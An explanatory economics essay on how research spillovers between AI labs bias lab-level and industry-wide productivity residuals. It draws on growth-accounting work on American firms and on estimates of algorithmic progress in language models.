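# Measuring AI progress lab by lab or for the whole industry: how research spillovers distort productivity residuals

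## What a productivity residual is, and how research passes between AI labs

A productivity residual is the growth in output that remains after subtracting the growth of the measured inputs. Economists have long used residuals to estimate technical progress, which cannot be measured directly, and researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted the method. They know at least roughly how much computing power went into a model, and they can test how well it performs. They attribute the part of an improvement that extra computing power does not explain to better methods.

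How fast AI would improve if AI systems did most of the research depends on how much progress a given amount of research produces, which forecasters use the residual to estimate. But the companies that build the leading models, known as labs, constantly learn from one another. Researchers change employers, read rivals' papers and take apart rivals' products. A lab's residual looks the same whether its good year came from its own staff's discoveries or someone else's. An analyst can avoid this problem by adding all the labs together, but then can't tell what each one contributed.

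### From Solow's residual to algorithmic efficiency

If a factory's output grows by 5 percent in a year while its labour and machinery, combined into one index, grow by 3 percent, the remaining 2 percent is the productivity residual. Economists name it after Robert Solow, who made this kind of growth accounting standard in the 1950s. Griliches (1998), in *Issues in Assessing the Contribution of Research and Development to Productivity Growth*, first published in 1979, defines productivity as A = Y/X, where Y is output and X is an index of inputs, so productivity growth is the growth rate of Y minus that of X. Inventions raise A, but so does anything else that raises output without raising measured inputs. For example, if a statistician counts workers but ignores that they have become better educated, the residual includes the output gained from their education.

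A hypothetical example from Griliches shows that a productivity residual can have little to do with where an idea came from. A new colour film costs $1 a roll to make. The industry had been selling 8,000 rolls of the old film at that price. If a public agency licenses the invention freely, competition keeps the price at $1 and sales rise to 10,000 rolls. Revenue and costs rise together, so measured productivity does not change, assuming the official price index ignores the better quality. If a private inventor holds a fully effective patent, the inventor sells 5,000 rolls at $5.01 each, and the industry's measured productivity rises by 250 percent. If the buyers are commercial photographers, who can now do without elaborate lighting, the gain appears in the accounts of the photographic services industry, so the total for the economy may be right even though the gain is credited to the wrong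 industry.

For AI, the output is a model's capability, and the main measured input is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The residual is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether AI could accelerate its own development, gives the example of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms made it 700 times faster to train a model that matches GPT-2's error at predicting text, so algorithmic efficiency rose 700-fold on that measure.

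The conventional calculation, as Cunningham and colleagues describe it, starts from the equation

C = A × T

where C is an index of capability, T is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. The index has to be one that would rise in step with compute if methods stood still. An analyst then computes A as C/T. Suppose a lab trains a new model with ten times the compute of its last one, and the new model performs as well as the old methods would have done with thirty times the compute. Algorithmic efficiency has tripled.

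This calculation doesn't examine algorithms directly, so A also includes the effects of cleaner training data, better tuning, answers copied from another lab's model and any error in the compute estimate. Cunningham and colleagues warn that compute estimates for models since 2024 are uncertain. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) call efficiency a latent variable, meaning that analysts infer it through a model rather than observe it. They give a cautionary example from national accounts. One estimate puts Chinese productivity growth from 1978 to 2004 at 3.6 percent a year, while another, based on a different series for real output, puts it at about zero.

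The equation may also be wrong. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress has been faster for large training runs than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case, C = min(A, T) × T, in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them. When T is smaller than A, C/T equals T, so the supposed measure of algorithms actually measures compute and would rise with every larger training run even if algorithms had not improved.

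### The return to research, for one lab or for all

Research produces efficiency, so analysts do a second round of accounting in which research effort (researchers' work and the compute they spend on experiments) is the input. The return to research is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from one percent more research. A common starting point is a law of motion that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, which Erdil and colleagues write as

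(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of efficiency, A. On the right side, I is research input, λ determines how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time, β determines how much harder progress becomes as efficiency rises, and θ is a constant. If A and I both grow exponentially at steady rates, the left side is constant, so the right side must be constant too. This requires β times the growth rate of A to equal λ times the growth rate of I. The return to research, λ/β, therefore equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. If both triple every year, the return is 1. Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method and recommend it only for rough estimates.

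The division makes sense only if the research in the denominator produced the efficiency in the numerator. In lab-level accounting, an analyst explains one lab's capability gains by that lab's own inputs plus a residual. Industry-level accounting does the same with the combined gains and inputs of all labs. The choice of boundary can change the estimated return a good deal. In Erdil and colleagues' example of computer chess, the relevant input could be the people who work on the best chess engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrow count often grows far faster because it starts from a lower base. Suppose (the figures are invented) that efficiency triples while the narrow count grows fivefold and the broad one doubles. The return is then about 0.7 on the narrow count and 1.6 on the broad one.

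Measuring the AI industry as a whole treats ideas that pass between labs as internal. It does not quite eliminate spillovers from outside, since ideas also come from universities and neighbouring fields.

### How research leaves a lab

A research spillover is a gain that one lab gets from another's research without paying the full cost of that research. Research passes between labs in four main ways. Labs publish papers and technical reports, and any rival can use the methods in them. Some labs release open weights, the parameters of a trained model, so that others can run, study and modify it. Researchers who change labs take with them what they know about which experiments worked. Rivals also imitate, either by rebuilding a method from public hints or by training their own model on the outputs of another lab's model.

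Researchers can reproduce much of a rival's advance with little information about how it works. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. After DeepMind unveiled it, a small academic team that knew the outline of its architecture but few of the details built a competitor, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. The team and DeepMind published their papers on the same day in July 2021. RoseTTAFold was good but less accurate, scoring about 80 percent on one measure from a protein-prediction contest, against 90 for AlphaFold 2.

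Copying also takes time and money. Epoch AI points out that a lab that understood a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run. The Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could simply copy the results. Research also passes from followers to leaders, since the big labs read the academic literature and can copy from open models, and researchers move in both directions. For these reasons, Epoch AI doubts that replicating others' innovations could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

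Griliches (1998), in *The Search for R&D Spillovers*, separates the ideas that one research team borrows from another, which he regards as true spillovers, from improved goods that a firm buys for less than their full value, which can look like spillovers. Banks and manufacturers gained from the computer industry's research because competition among computer makers kept prices down, and statisticians who failed to adjust for quality then attributed the gain to the wrong industry. A lab that pays for access to a rival's model and trains on its outputs doesn't fit neatly into either category. It has bought a product, at a price that may not reflect the research behind it, but what it gains is close to knowledge.

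### Own return and industry return

One equation is enough to keep the two levels of accounting apart:

ln A_i = b ln R_i + c ln S_i

A_i is the algorithmic efficiency of lab i, R_i is its own research, and S_i is its spillover pool, the outside research it can draw on. Without the logarithms, the equation is A_i = R_i^b × S_i^c. The coefficient b is the own return, the percentage gain in a lab's efficiency when that lab alone does one percent more research. When every lab does one percent more, each lab's pool also grows by one percent, so each lab's efficiency rises by b + c percent, which is the industry return.

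This is a stripped-down version of the model that Griliches set out in 1979. In his version the output of firm i is

Y_i = B × X_i^(1−γ) × K_i^γ × K_a^μ

where X_i stands for ordinary inputs, K_i for the knowledge the firm has built up through its own research, K_a for the summed knowledge of all firms in the industry, and B for a constant. To get from the firm to the industry, he assumes that all firms face the same prices and choose their inputs optimally. The ratio of K_i to X_i is then the same everywhere, and adding up the firms gives an industry output of B × X_a^(1−γ) × K_a^(γ+μ), with X_a the sum of the ordinary inputs. The exponent on knowledge is γ for a firm and γ + μ for the industry, so γ corresponds to b and μ to c. (His pool includes the firm's own knowledge, which matters little among hundreds of firms and rather more among a handful of labs.) Griliches conceded that the derivation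 rests on "a whole string of untenable assumptions". He offered it as a way to reconcile firm-level with aggregate findings, and it does that job well.

Griliches suggests weighting each outside source in the pool by the fraction of its knowledge that the receiving firm can effectively borrow. That fraction presumably shrinks as technological distance grows. Makers of photographic equipment and makers of scientific instruments, for example, may work on similar problems even if they buy little from each other. For AI labs, the weights would also have to reflect secrecy.

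Suppose there are three labs of equal size, each lab's pool is the other two labs' research, and b = 0.3 and c = 0.7. These values are illustrative, not estimates, but they add up to 1, the value Cunningham and colleagues give for the return to research.

If all three labs triple their research, each lab's own effort contributes a factor of 3^0.3, or 1.4, and its pool contributes a factor of 3^0.7, or 2.2. Their product before rounding is 3, so every lab's efficiency triples. If one lab instead keeps its research constant while the other two triple theirs, its efficiency still rises by a factor of 2.2, all of it from the pool. If a lab does no research at all, the equation gives it an efficiency of zero, however large the pool. That seems roughly right, since someone at the lab has to read other labs' papers for it to benefit from them.

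If one lab multiplies its research by nine while the others triple theirs, its efficiency rises by a factor of 9^0.3 × 3^0.7, or 4.2. Its managers would have expected a factor of 9, because in their own records efficiency had tripled whenever research tripled, which implies a return of 1.

The other two labs gain more than the ambitious lab does. Each sees its pool grow from two units of research to twelve, nine from the ambitious lab and three from the other, and so gains 3^0.3 × 6^0.7, or 4.9x. With results like these, a lab would soon question whether to pay for research at all. Epoch AI makes a related point in a footnote that refers to the economist Kenneth Arrow: if spillovers spared followers the cost of experiments, the leaders would have less reason to do the research. Real labs still spend heavily on research, perhaps because spillovers among them are weaker or slower than in the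 example, or because a lead of a few months is very valuable.

### Why common growth hides the split

The ambitious lab could not have foreseen the problem from the labs' shared history. When its own research and its pool both grow by a factor m, ln A_i rises by (b + c) × ln m, which depends only on the sum of the two coefficients. Any b and c that add up to 1 therefore fit that history perfectly. Their predictions differ only when one lab's research grows at a different rate from the others'.

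| Own return b | Pool coefficient c | Each lab's gain if all triple their research | A lab's gain if it freezes while the others triple | A lab's gain if it multiplies by nine while the others triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3x | 1x | 9x |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 3x | 1.4x | 6.5x |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 3x | 2.2x | 4.2x |
| 0 | 1 | 3x | 3x | 3x |

More years of the same kind of data would not help. Griliches counted this problem, which statisticians call multicollinearity, among the serious difficulties of this kind of study, because most of the variables of interest tend to move together over time and space. The problem is particularly bad in AI, since the leading labs have all been adding staff and chips quickly. Erdil and colleagues report a more basic problem, which is that in many practical cases no measure of research input fits the data significantly better than the assumption that research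 has no effect (λ = 0). An analyst who cannot detect the overall effect of research is unlikely to be able to divide it between one lab and its rivals.

Comparing labs with one another at a single moment can at best reveal b. Labs in one industry draw on much the same pool of research, so the pool adds the same amount to each lab's efficiency and drops out of the comparison. In principle, an analyst could estimate b from such a comparison, estimate b + c from the industry's growth over time, and subtract to get c. In practice, both estimates pick up other effects. Labs that do more research also tend to have more of other things, and success funds further research, so causation runs in both directions. The industry's growth over time includes the effect of everything else that changed in those years.

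Even the sum b + c applies only at a given level of openness. Suppose all three labs triple their research as before, but publish less and guard their methods better, so the share of outside research that reaches each lab falls by half. The pool then grows by a factor of 1.5, and each lab gains about 1.8x instead of the 3x expected from its record. An industry return measured when labs published freely may therefore be too high for years when they do not.

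To separate b from c, an analyst needs labs whose research has grown at a different rate from their pools, or labs whose pools differ from each other. Such cases are much easier to find in other industries, which have thousands of firms spread over many technologies, and economists have used those industries to estimate the size of spillovers.

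## Research spillovers among American firms and industries

A maker of disk drives may gain a lot from a chip designer's research, while a drug company gains almost nothing from it. Differences like these let economists estimate how much outside research is worth.

Griliches began his 1979 article by describing two ways to study the subject. Historians of particular inventions can trace who learned what from whom, but they tend to choose inventions that succeeded. Other economists estimate a production function, which is an equation for output. Griliches's version included both a firm's own research and its industry's. With such an equation, economists can estimate spillovers from company accounts if they can decide whose research belongs in the pool each firm draws on.

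### Weighting outside research by closeness

Jaffe (1986), in *Technological Opportunity and Spillovers of R&D*, used patents to measure the technological distance that Griliches had proposed as a guide. The American patent office sorts inventions into several hundred technology classes, and a firm's patents show roughly how it divides its research among them. The closeness of firms i and j is

TECH_ij = (T_i · T_j) / (|T_i| × |T_j|)

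where T_i lists the share of firm i's patents in each class, T_i · T_j multiplies the two firms' shares class by class and adds up the results, and |T_i| is the square root of T_i · T_i. The measure runs from 0 for firms with no class in common to 1 for firms with identical shares.

Suppose one firm has half its patents in chips and half in displays, and another has half in displays and half in batteries. Then T_i · T_j is 0.25, and |T_i| and |T_j| are both the square root of 0.5, so the closeness is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5. If the second firm has built up $100 million of research, it adds $50 million to the first firm's pool.

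Jaffe found that firms whose technological neighbours do a lot of research produce more patents per dollar of their own research spending. Firms that do a lot of research themselves benefit most, perhaps because a firm needs its own researchers to use outside ideas. But in profits and market value, firms whose research was about one standard deviation below the average were worse off overall because of their neighbours' research.

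A likely reason is that neighbours are often competitors. A firm can learn from a rival's discovery but also lose customers because of it, and its profits reflect both. In an earlier working paper, *Market Demand, Technological Opportunity and Research Spillovers on R&D Intensity and Productivity*, Jaffe located firms by their sales as well as their patents, but he could not separate the technological effect from the market effect in explaining productivity growth.

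### Learning from rivals and losing sales to them

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects using panel data, which follow the same firms over time, on publicly listed American companies from the early 1980s to 2001. The sample had 705 firms, according to a later update of the study, *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019). The median firm had about 3,800 employees.

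The method uses each firm's patents to measure how close it is to other firms in technology, as in Jaffe's study, and its sales across industries to measure how close it is to them in the product market. Each firm therefore has two pools of outside research, one from firms with similar technology and one from firms that sell similar products. A firm should gain from a neighbour's research if the two use the same technology but sell to different customers, and lose from it if they sell competing products based on unrelated technologies.

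The separation works only if the two pools differ. They overlap, but only moderately, with a correlation (in logarithms) of 0.43 in the update's data.

The original results fit the predictions. When the technology pool grew by 1 percent, a firm's market value relative to its capital rose by about 0.38 percent, and its productivity by about 0.19 percent. When product-market rivals' research grew by 1 percent, market value fell by about 0.08 percent but productivity hardly changed, as expected if rivals take a firm's customers without affecting its efficiency. Rivalry effects were larger in pharmaceuticals than in computer hardware or medical devices, arguably because drug companies can respond to a rival's success with a similar drug.

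Firms with similar technology may prosper together without learning from each other, which makes spillovers hard to identify. Charles Manski called this difficulty the reflection problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993). Someone who sees a person and a mirror image move together cannot tell from the movements alone which causes the other. Similarly, when the results of a group's members rise and fall with the group's average, the members may be influencing one another, or they may resemble each other or face the same conditions. Battery makers could all improve because they read each other's patents or because a supplier sold them a better material. Two AI labs that improve in the same year may have exchanged ideas or bought the same new chips.

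To get around this problem, Bloom and colleagues looked for something that changes the neighbours' research without directly affecting the firm itself. They used changes in federal and state tax incentives for research. The update calculates the tax-adjusted cost of research as

ρ = (1 − k − τ) / (1 − τ)

where k is the combined rate of state and federal research credits and τ is the combined corporate tax rate. With a tax rate of 30 percent and credits of 7 percent, for example, ρ is 0.63/0.70, or 0.9, so research costs 10 percent less than it would without the credits.

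Firms face different research costs because their inventors work in different states, which offer different tax credits, and because the federal credit depends partly on a firm's history. When a state raises its credit, firms with inventors there have a reason to do more research, which gives firms in other states working on similar technologies more outside research to draw on. If those firms then become more productive, a boom in the technologies they share is a less likely explanation. The method assumes that legislators did not change the credits in response to the prospects of those technologies.

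With the tax method, Lucking and colleagues' estimate of the technology pool's effect on market value fell by about two-thirds, from 0.32 to 0.10. The first estimate may have been too high because good news about a technology raises the share prices of all the firms that use it and also leads them to do more research. The estimated effect on productivity rose slightly, from 0.24 to 0.29, so the evidence that firms learn from their neighbours is more robust for productivity than for share prices.

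### Private and social returns

The private return to research is the extra output that a firm gets from adding a dollar to its research stock, the research it has built up over the years. The social return is the extra output of all firms together. Lucking and colleagues calculate them as

private return = (Y/G) × (ψ1 − σγ)

social return = (Y/G) × (ψ1 + ψ2)

Y/G is the ratio of output to the research stock, which is 2.345 for the median firm. ψ1 is the percentage rise in output from a 1 percent increase in the firm's own research (0.015), and ψ2 is the rise from a 1 percent larger technology pool (0.231). γ is the effect of rivals' research on market value (−0.086), and σ is the share of that effect due to lost output rather than lower prices. The economists assume this share is half. The private return is 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.043), or 13.6 percent, and the social return is 2.345 × (0.015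 + 0.231), or 57.7 percent.

Only 3.5 percentage points of the private return come from higher productivity at the firm that did the research. The other 10.1 points come from sales taken from rivals, which the social return leaves out because one firm gains what another loses. About 54 points of the social return go to other firms. An economist who studied only the firm that paid for the research would therefore miss nearly all of the productivity growth it caused. Studying only the firms that benefited could lead the economist to attribute that growth to those firms' own staff.

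| | Bloom and colleagues | Lucking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 705 | 1,985 |
| Period | Early 1980s to 2001 | 1980 to 2015 |
| Gain in output from 1% more of a firm's own research | 0.043% | 0.015% |
| Gain in output from a 1% larger technology pool | 0.191% | 0.236% |
| Private return | 20.7% | 13.6% |
| Social return | 55.0% | 57.7% |

(The table gives the pool effect from the update's main specification. For the social return, the economists used the very similar 0.231 from a version without product-market rivalry.)

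In both samples, the pool has a larger estimated effect than a firm's own research, which accounts for about 18 percent of the combined effect in the original sample and about 6 percent in the update. Both estimates of the effect of own research may well be too low, because a firm's headcount already includes its researchers and the equation attributes part of their contribution to labour.

The estimated pool effect also depends on how economists define closeness. Jaffe's measure allows no spillovers between different patent classes, however similar they are. Bloom and colleagues devised an alternative that treats two classes as close if the same firms often patent in both, as with computer processing and computer input/output. In the update, using this alternative raises the pool's estimated effect on market value by about 60 percent and its effect on productivity from 0.24 to 0.27.

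Lucking and colleagues found little change in the returns to research over thirty years. Using national data for the ratio of output to research, they estimated that the social return went from 64 percent in 1985 to 61 percent in 2015, and the private return from 15 to 18 percent. The main exception was the dot-com boom. Between 1995 and 2004, the technology pool's effect on market value was on average 48 percent larger than in the late 1980s, while its effect on productivity rose only slightly, and only in the first half of that decade. The economists attribute the difference to investors' enthusiasm for firms that did a lot of research.

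They also compared this stability with the growth of the whole economy. If knowledge doesn't become obsolete, each year's research R adds to the stock of knowledge A, so the growth rate of knowledge, g, is R/A. If a 1 percent larger stock raises output Y by s percent, an extra unit of knowledge raises output by s × Y/A, or s × g / (R/Y). With invented values of 0.2 for s, 5 percent for g and 2 percent of output spent on research, the social return is 50 percent. Since g and R/Y have been broadly stable in the United States, the social return should be stable too. This is a useful check on the trend, but it does not independently confirm that the return is about 58 percent.

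The figures are averages that rest on strong simplifications. The formulas for the returns assume that all firms are equal in size and equally connected to one another, whereas Bloom and colleagues found that smaller firms generate lower social returns because they work in technological niches. The update's patent data end in 2006, so its measure of which firms are technologically close was out of date by 2015. Patents also reveal little about firms that keep their methods secret or publish them without patenting them.

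It would be hard to repeat the exercise for a handful of AI labs, because the pools of outside research they draw on are too similar. But the American evidence does show that spillovers can be several times larger than the gains a firm gets from its own research.

### How productivity adds up

Economists can also study spillovers by comparing firms or industries with the total they belong to. If firms or industries gain from each other's research, the total might show effects that are missing from its parts. To make this comparison, economists need to know what the total would be without spillovers, and a simple average doesn't give the right figure when firms buy from each other.

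Suppose a cloud company sells $60 million of computing to a lab, which sells $100 million of services to the public, and neither buys anything else from other firms. Value added, which is sales minus purchases from other firms, is $60 million for the cloud company and $40 million for the lab, or $100 million in total. Suppose both then become 1 percent more productive. With the same staff and machines, the cloud company supplies $0.6 million more computing, which the lab turns into $0.6 million more services. The lab's own improvement adds another $1 million. Total output rises by 1.6 percent, although each firm's productivity rose by only 1 percent.

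Evsey Domar worked out the right weights in *On the Measurement of Technological Change* (1961). Each unit's weight is its sales divided by the total value added of the economy:

growth of total productivity = Σ (sales of unit i / total value added) × growth of unit i's productivity

The weights here are 0.6 and 1.0. They add up to more than 1 because the cloud company's improvement passes through the lab on its way to the public. In *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs* (1978), Charles Hulten showed that in an efficient, competitive economy, each weight also gives the effect of a small improvement in that unit on total output. An analyst doesn't need to trace the computing through the lab, because the price of computing already reflects its value to the lab.

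When one lab uses another's research without paying for it, the transfer has no price, and productivity residuals don't show which lab's research caused the gain. Suppose two labs each sell $50 million of services to the public and buy nothing from each other, so each has a weight of 0.5. One lab's research makes it 10 percent more productive, and the other reads the published results and becomes 6 percent more productive. Total productivity rises by 8 percent, which equals the weighted sum of the residuals. But an analyst who estimates the research's value to the economy by multiplying the first lab's gain by its weight gets only 5 percent. The other 3 points are in the second lab's residual, so adding up what each lab's research did for that lab gives less than the total.

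If the second lab pays for what it learns, the result depends on the price, as Lucking and colleagues point out for patent licences. When a firm pays full value for another's knowledge, its market value should not rise, and any rise beyond the payment counts as a spillover. Research can also raise productivity in the industries that buy the resulting products, as with Griliches's colour film. The National Bureau of Economic Research chapter *R&D and Productivity Growth at Industry Level* therefore classifies research spending by type of product, which comes closer to showing who uses the results.

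### When a gap between levels is not a spillover

In *External Effects in U.S. Procyclical Productivity* (1992), Ricardo Caballero and Richard Lyons compared individual manufacturing industries with American manufacturing as a whole. They found that when total manufacturing expanded, an industry's productivity rose by more than the growth of its own inputs could explain. This effect did not appear when an industry expanded on its own. Caballero and Lyons interpreted the difference as a spillover, in which activity in one industry makes others more productive.

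Susanto Basu and John Fernald challenged this reading in *Are Apparent Productive Spillovers a Figment of Specification Error?* (1995). They also found large spillovers when they used value-added data. But the spillovers almost disappeared when they used gross output, which does not subtract purchased materials, and counted those materials as an input.

The explanation depends on how statisticians calculate the growth of value added. They subtract the growth of materials, weighted by the share of revenue that a firm spends on them, from the growth of output. Under perfect competition, that share equals the contribution of materials to output. If a firm can charge more than its costs, materials contribute more than their share of revenue, and some of their contribution stays in value added.

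If a factory spends 60 percent of its revenue on materials and charges 10 percent more than its costs, one percent more materials raises its output by 0.66 percent rather than 0.6. Assuming constant returns to scale, one percent more labour and machinery raises output by 0.34 percent. In a boom, the factory uses 10 percent more materials and 5 percent more labour and machinery, so its output grows by 6.6 + 1.7, or 8.3 percent. The statistician subtracts 6 percent for materials and divides the remaining 2.3 by 0.4, the share of value added in revenue, which gives estimated value-added growth of 5.75 percent. Since labour and machinery grew by 5 percent, the accounts show a productivity gain of 0.75 percent, although the factory's actual productivity has not changed.

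In a boom, many industries increase their use of materials faster than their use of labour and machinery. The false gain therefore rises and falls with total manufacturing, and appears in a regression as an effect of that total. The pattern Caballero and Lyons found in their data seems to have come mostly from how output was measured.

A similar objection partly applies to the research studies. Lucking and colleagues model sales as a function of labour, capital and research, but omit purchased materials. If technologically close firms start buying more components at the same time, some of the growth in their sales could be mistaken for learning. Controls for industry sales and for each year should remove part of this error, and the tax method should remove more, so the error probably does not account for an effect as large as the one they found.

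Industry productivity can also rise without any lab becoming more productive. If customers move from a less productive lab to a more productive one, and staff and chips move with them, the industry produces more from the same inputs.

In AI, the most obvious risk is that analysts will leave out an input. Suppose that in one year every lab doubled its spending on training problems written by outside experts, but an analyst measured only training compute. The labs' residuals would rise together, and each would seem to depend on the industry's progress, as in Caballero and Lyons's data. The analyst could easily mistake the shared increase in spending for ideas spreading quickly between labs.

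## Estimates of algorithmic progress for the whole field

Most estimates of algorithmic progress pool models from many labs and treat the whole field as one producer. The central estimates range from about 3x to 60x a year, depending on which models analysts follow and what they count as an input.

### Fitting one trend to many labs' models

The best-known estimate, 3x a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected results, mostly from published papers, for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured output by loss, the size of a model's errors when it predicts text, on three standard text collections.

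They began with a scaling law, an equation for how loss falls as models grow:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the amount of text it trains on. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become, and A, B, α and β are constants. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D.

To allow for better methods, they replaced N and D with effective values that grow over time:

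N_eff = N × e^(g_N × t)

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × t)

where t is the number of years between a base date and the model's publication. If g_N is 0.5, for example, a model with a billion parameters does the work of one with 1.65 billion from a year earlier. The researchers then looked for the values of g_N and g_D that best explain why later models make smaller errors than earlier ones of the same size. Since compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the rate g_N + g_D even if actual compute stays the same.

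In Ho and colleagues' preferred version of their model, algorithmic progress doubles effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is 2.7x a year, with a range of 1.8x to 6.3x. The ten best of about 90 versions gave a median of 7.8 months, or 2.9x a year. Progress at this pace from 2014 to 2023 would multiply effective compute by about 22,000, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. Ho and colleagues admitted that they had not seen an efficiency gain of even 10,000x anywhere in their data.

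The equation gives all labs the same efficiency on the same date. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho later called this assumption clearly false, because some labs have better algorithms and data than others. He was responding to Parker Whitfill, who had argued that the assumption could make the estimate of growth much too high or much too low. According to Ho, true growth might be as much as nine times slower than the estimate.

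An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose tenfold more compute adds one point to a capability score, and a year of better methods also adds one point, so algorithmic progress is 10x a year. An analyst who doesn't know this estimates the value of compute by comparing two labs. The lab with ten times the compute also has methods that are half a point better, so it leads by 1.5 points, and the analyst concludes that tenfold compute is worth 1.5 points. A year later, both labs use ten times more compute and score two points higher. The analyst credits 1.5 points to compute and 0.5 to methods, which gives progress of 10^(0.5/1.5), or 2.2x, instead of 10x. If the lab with more compute instead has methods that are half a point worse, it leads by only 0.5 points, and the same calculation gives 10^(1.5/0.5), or 1,000x.

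*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates with similar halving times: 8 months from the 2024 study, 6 months from a guess of 4x a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 7.5 months from a study of prices that found 3x a year. The price study tracked open models and adjusted for cheaper hardware. But a model can become cheaper to run without becoming cheaper to train, so these estimates don't confirm one another.

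### Replacing loss with benchmark scores

Predicting text is only a small part of what people now want from a model, and most benchmarks become too easy within a few years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and estimates both together. Researchers can then compare two models even if nobody has run them on the same benchmark. Epoch AI uses the same approach, on a different scale, for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

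The estimate of efficiency comes from

C = k × ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is the value of compute and b is the quality of its methods. To find k, the researchers used three families of Llama models from Meta. Models in one family share a training recipe, so the differences between them should reflect compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Among models that set a new record for capability, b rose by 0.297 a year, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell about sixfold a year.

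This estimate covers the whole field but depends on twelve models from one company. Estimating k from Llama 2 alone gives 4x, while estimating it from Llama 3.1 alone gives 20x. Ho and colleagues (2025) could not explain the difference. Across the three families, the confidence intervals run from 1x to 50x. When the researchers estimated k from every model with a known compute figure, they got 2.7x, which they considered too low because later models tend to have both more compute and better methods. A plain regression on compute and release date gave 20x.

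In his 2026 essay, Ho put his best guess for algorithmic progress at 10x a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 50x. He meant this to include post-training, the tuning and practice on tasks that follow a model's initial training on text. Epoch AI has too little public data on post-training compute to calculate a trend, so the 10x is a judgement informed by several weak estimates.

### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

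Frontier progress is the improvement in methods among models that set new records. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an earlier model's score. Estimates of catch-up progress tend to be much higher.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, estimated the catch-up rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of a combined benchmark score, Scher found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and drew a line through them. The slope shows how fast the compute needed to reach that level fell. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median slope was 16x a year, and an average using Scher's own weights was about 60x.

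Each line passes through only a few models, so the slopes vary a lot. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the figures for scores of 30, 35 and 40 range from 17x to 26x a year. According to Epoch AI, the line for a score of 45 implies 30,000x. Scher expected 20x for the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 200x.

The choice of performance level can also bias the result, as Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress* explains for image recognition. Early methods can reach an easy level with a bit more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter little. If the level is hard, early methods might need almost unlimited compute to reach it, which makes better algorithms seem to explain nearly all the progress.

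A more basic reason for the high catch-up rate is that followers can learn from the leader. They know that the score is possible, can often read how the leader reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs, a technique called distillation. These advantages let followers reach an old score with much less compute, but as Epoch AI notes, they don't let a lab set a new record with the same compute.

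Suppose a leader uses 100 units of compute to reach a score, and a year later a follower uses the leader's model to reach the same score with 5 units. The catch-up rate is 20x, but this calculation omits the leader's 100 units, which the follower also depended on. A catch-up rate is a lab-level residual for whichever follower uses the least compute, and it includes everything that follower took from the leaders. It is the right number for predicting how soon a smaller developer will match today's best model, but a poor guide to how fast the best model will improve.

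Ho and colleagues (2025) found a smaller gap when they followed the models with the best methods for their compute (the highest b) instead of those that set records. Progress rose from 6x to 9x a year. They excluded distilled models, though developers often don't disclose whether a model is distilled.

| Estimate | What it follows | Central figure per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss of published models, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.8x to 6.3x |
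| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Record-setting models | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Models with the best methods for their compute | 9x | 3x to 40x |
| Epoch AI (2026) | A judgement, including post-training | 10x | 2x to 50x |
| MIRI (2025) | Cheapest models to reach old scores | 16x to 60x | 2x to 200x, for a forecast of 20x |

### What pooling solves and what it leaves

Pooling the labs cancels out the effect of copying between them. If one lab finds a better training method and three rivals copy it, all four labs' residuals rise, but the method counts only once in a field-wide estimate, with the research of all four labs as the input.

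Copying cancels out only if both the copier and the source are inside the industry, and it's not obvious where the industry ends. Besides the universities, programmers outside the labs contribute free software that makes chips run faster. FlashAttention, for example, reduces the time and energy that training takes without changing the number of operations. An analyst will therefore count the gain as more compute when measuring compute in FLOP, but as better methods when measuring it in dollars. The same is true of gains from chip makers' work.

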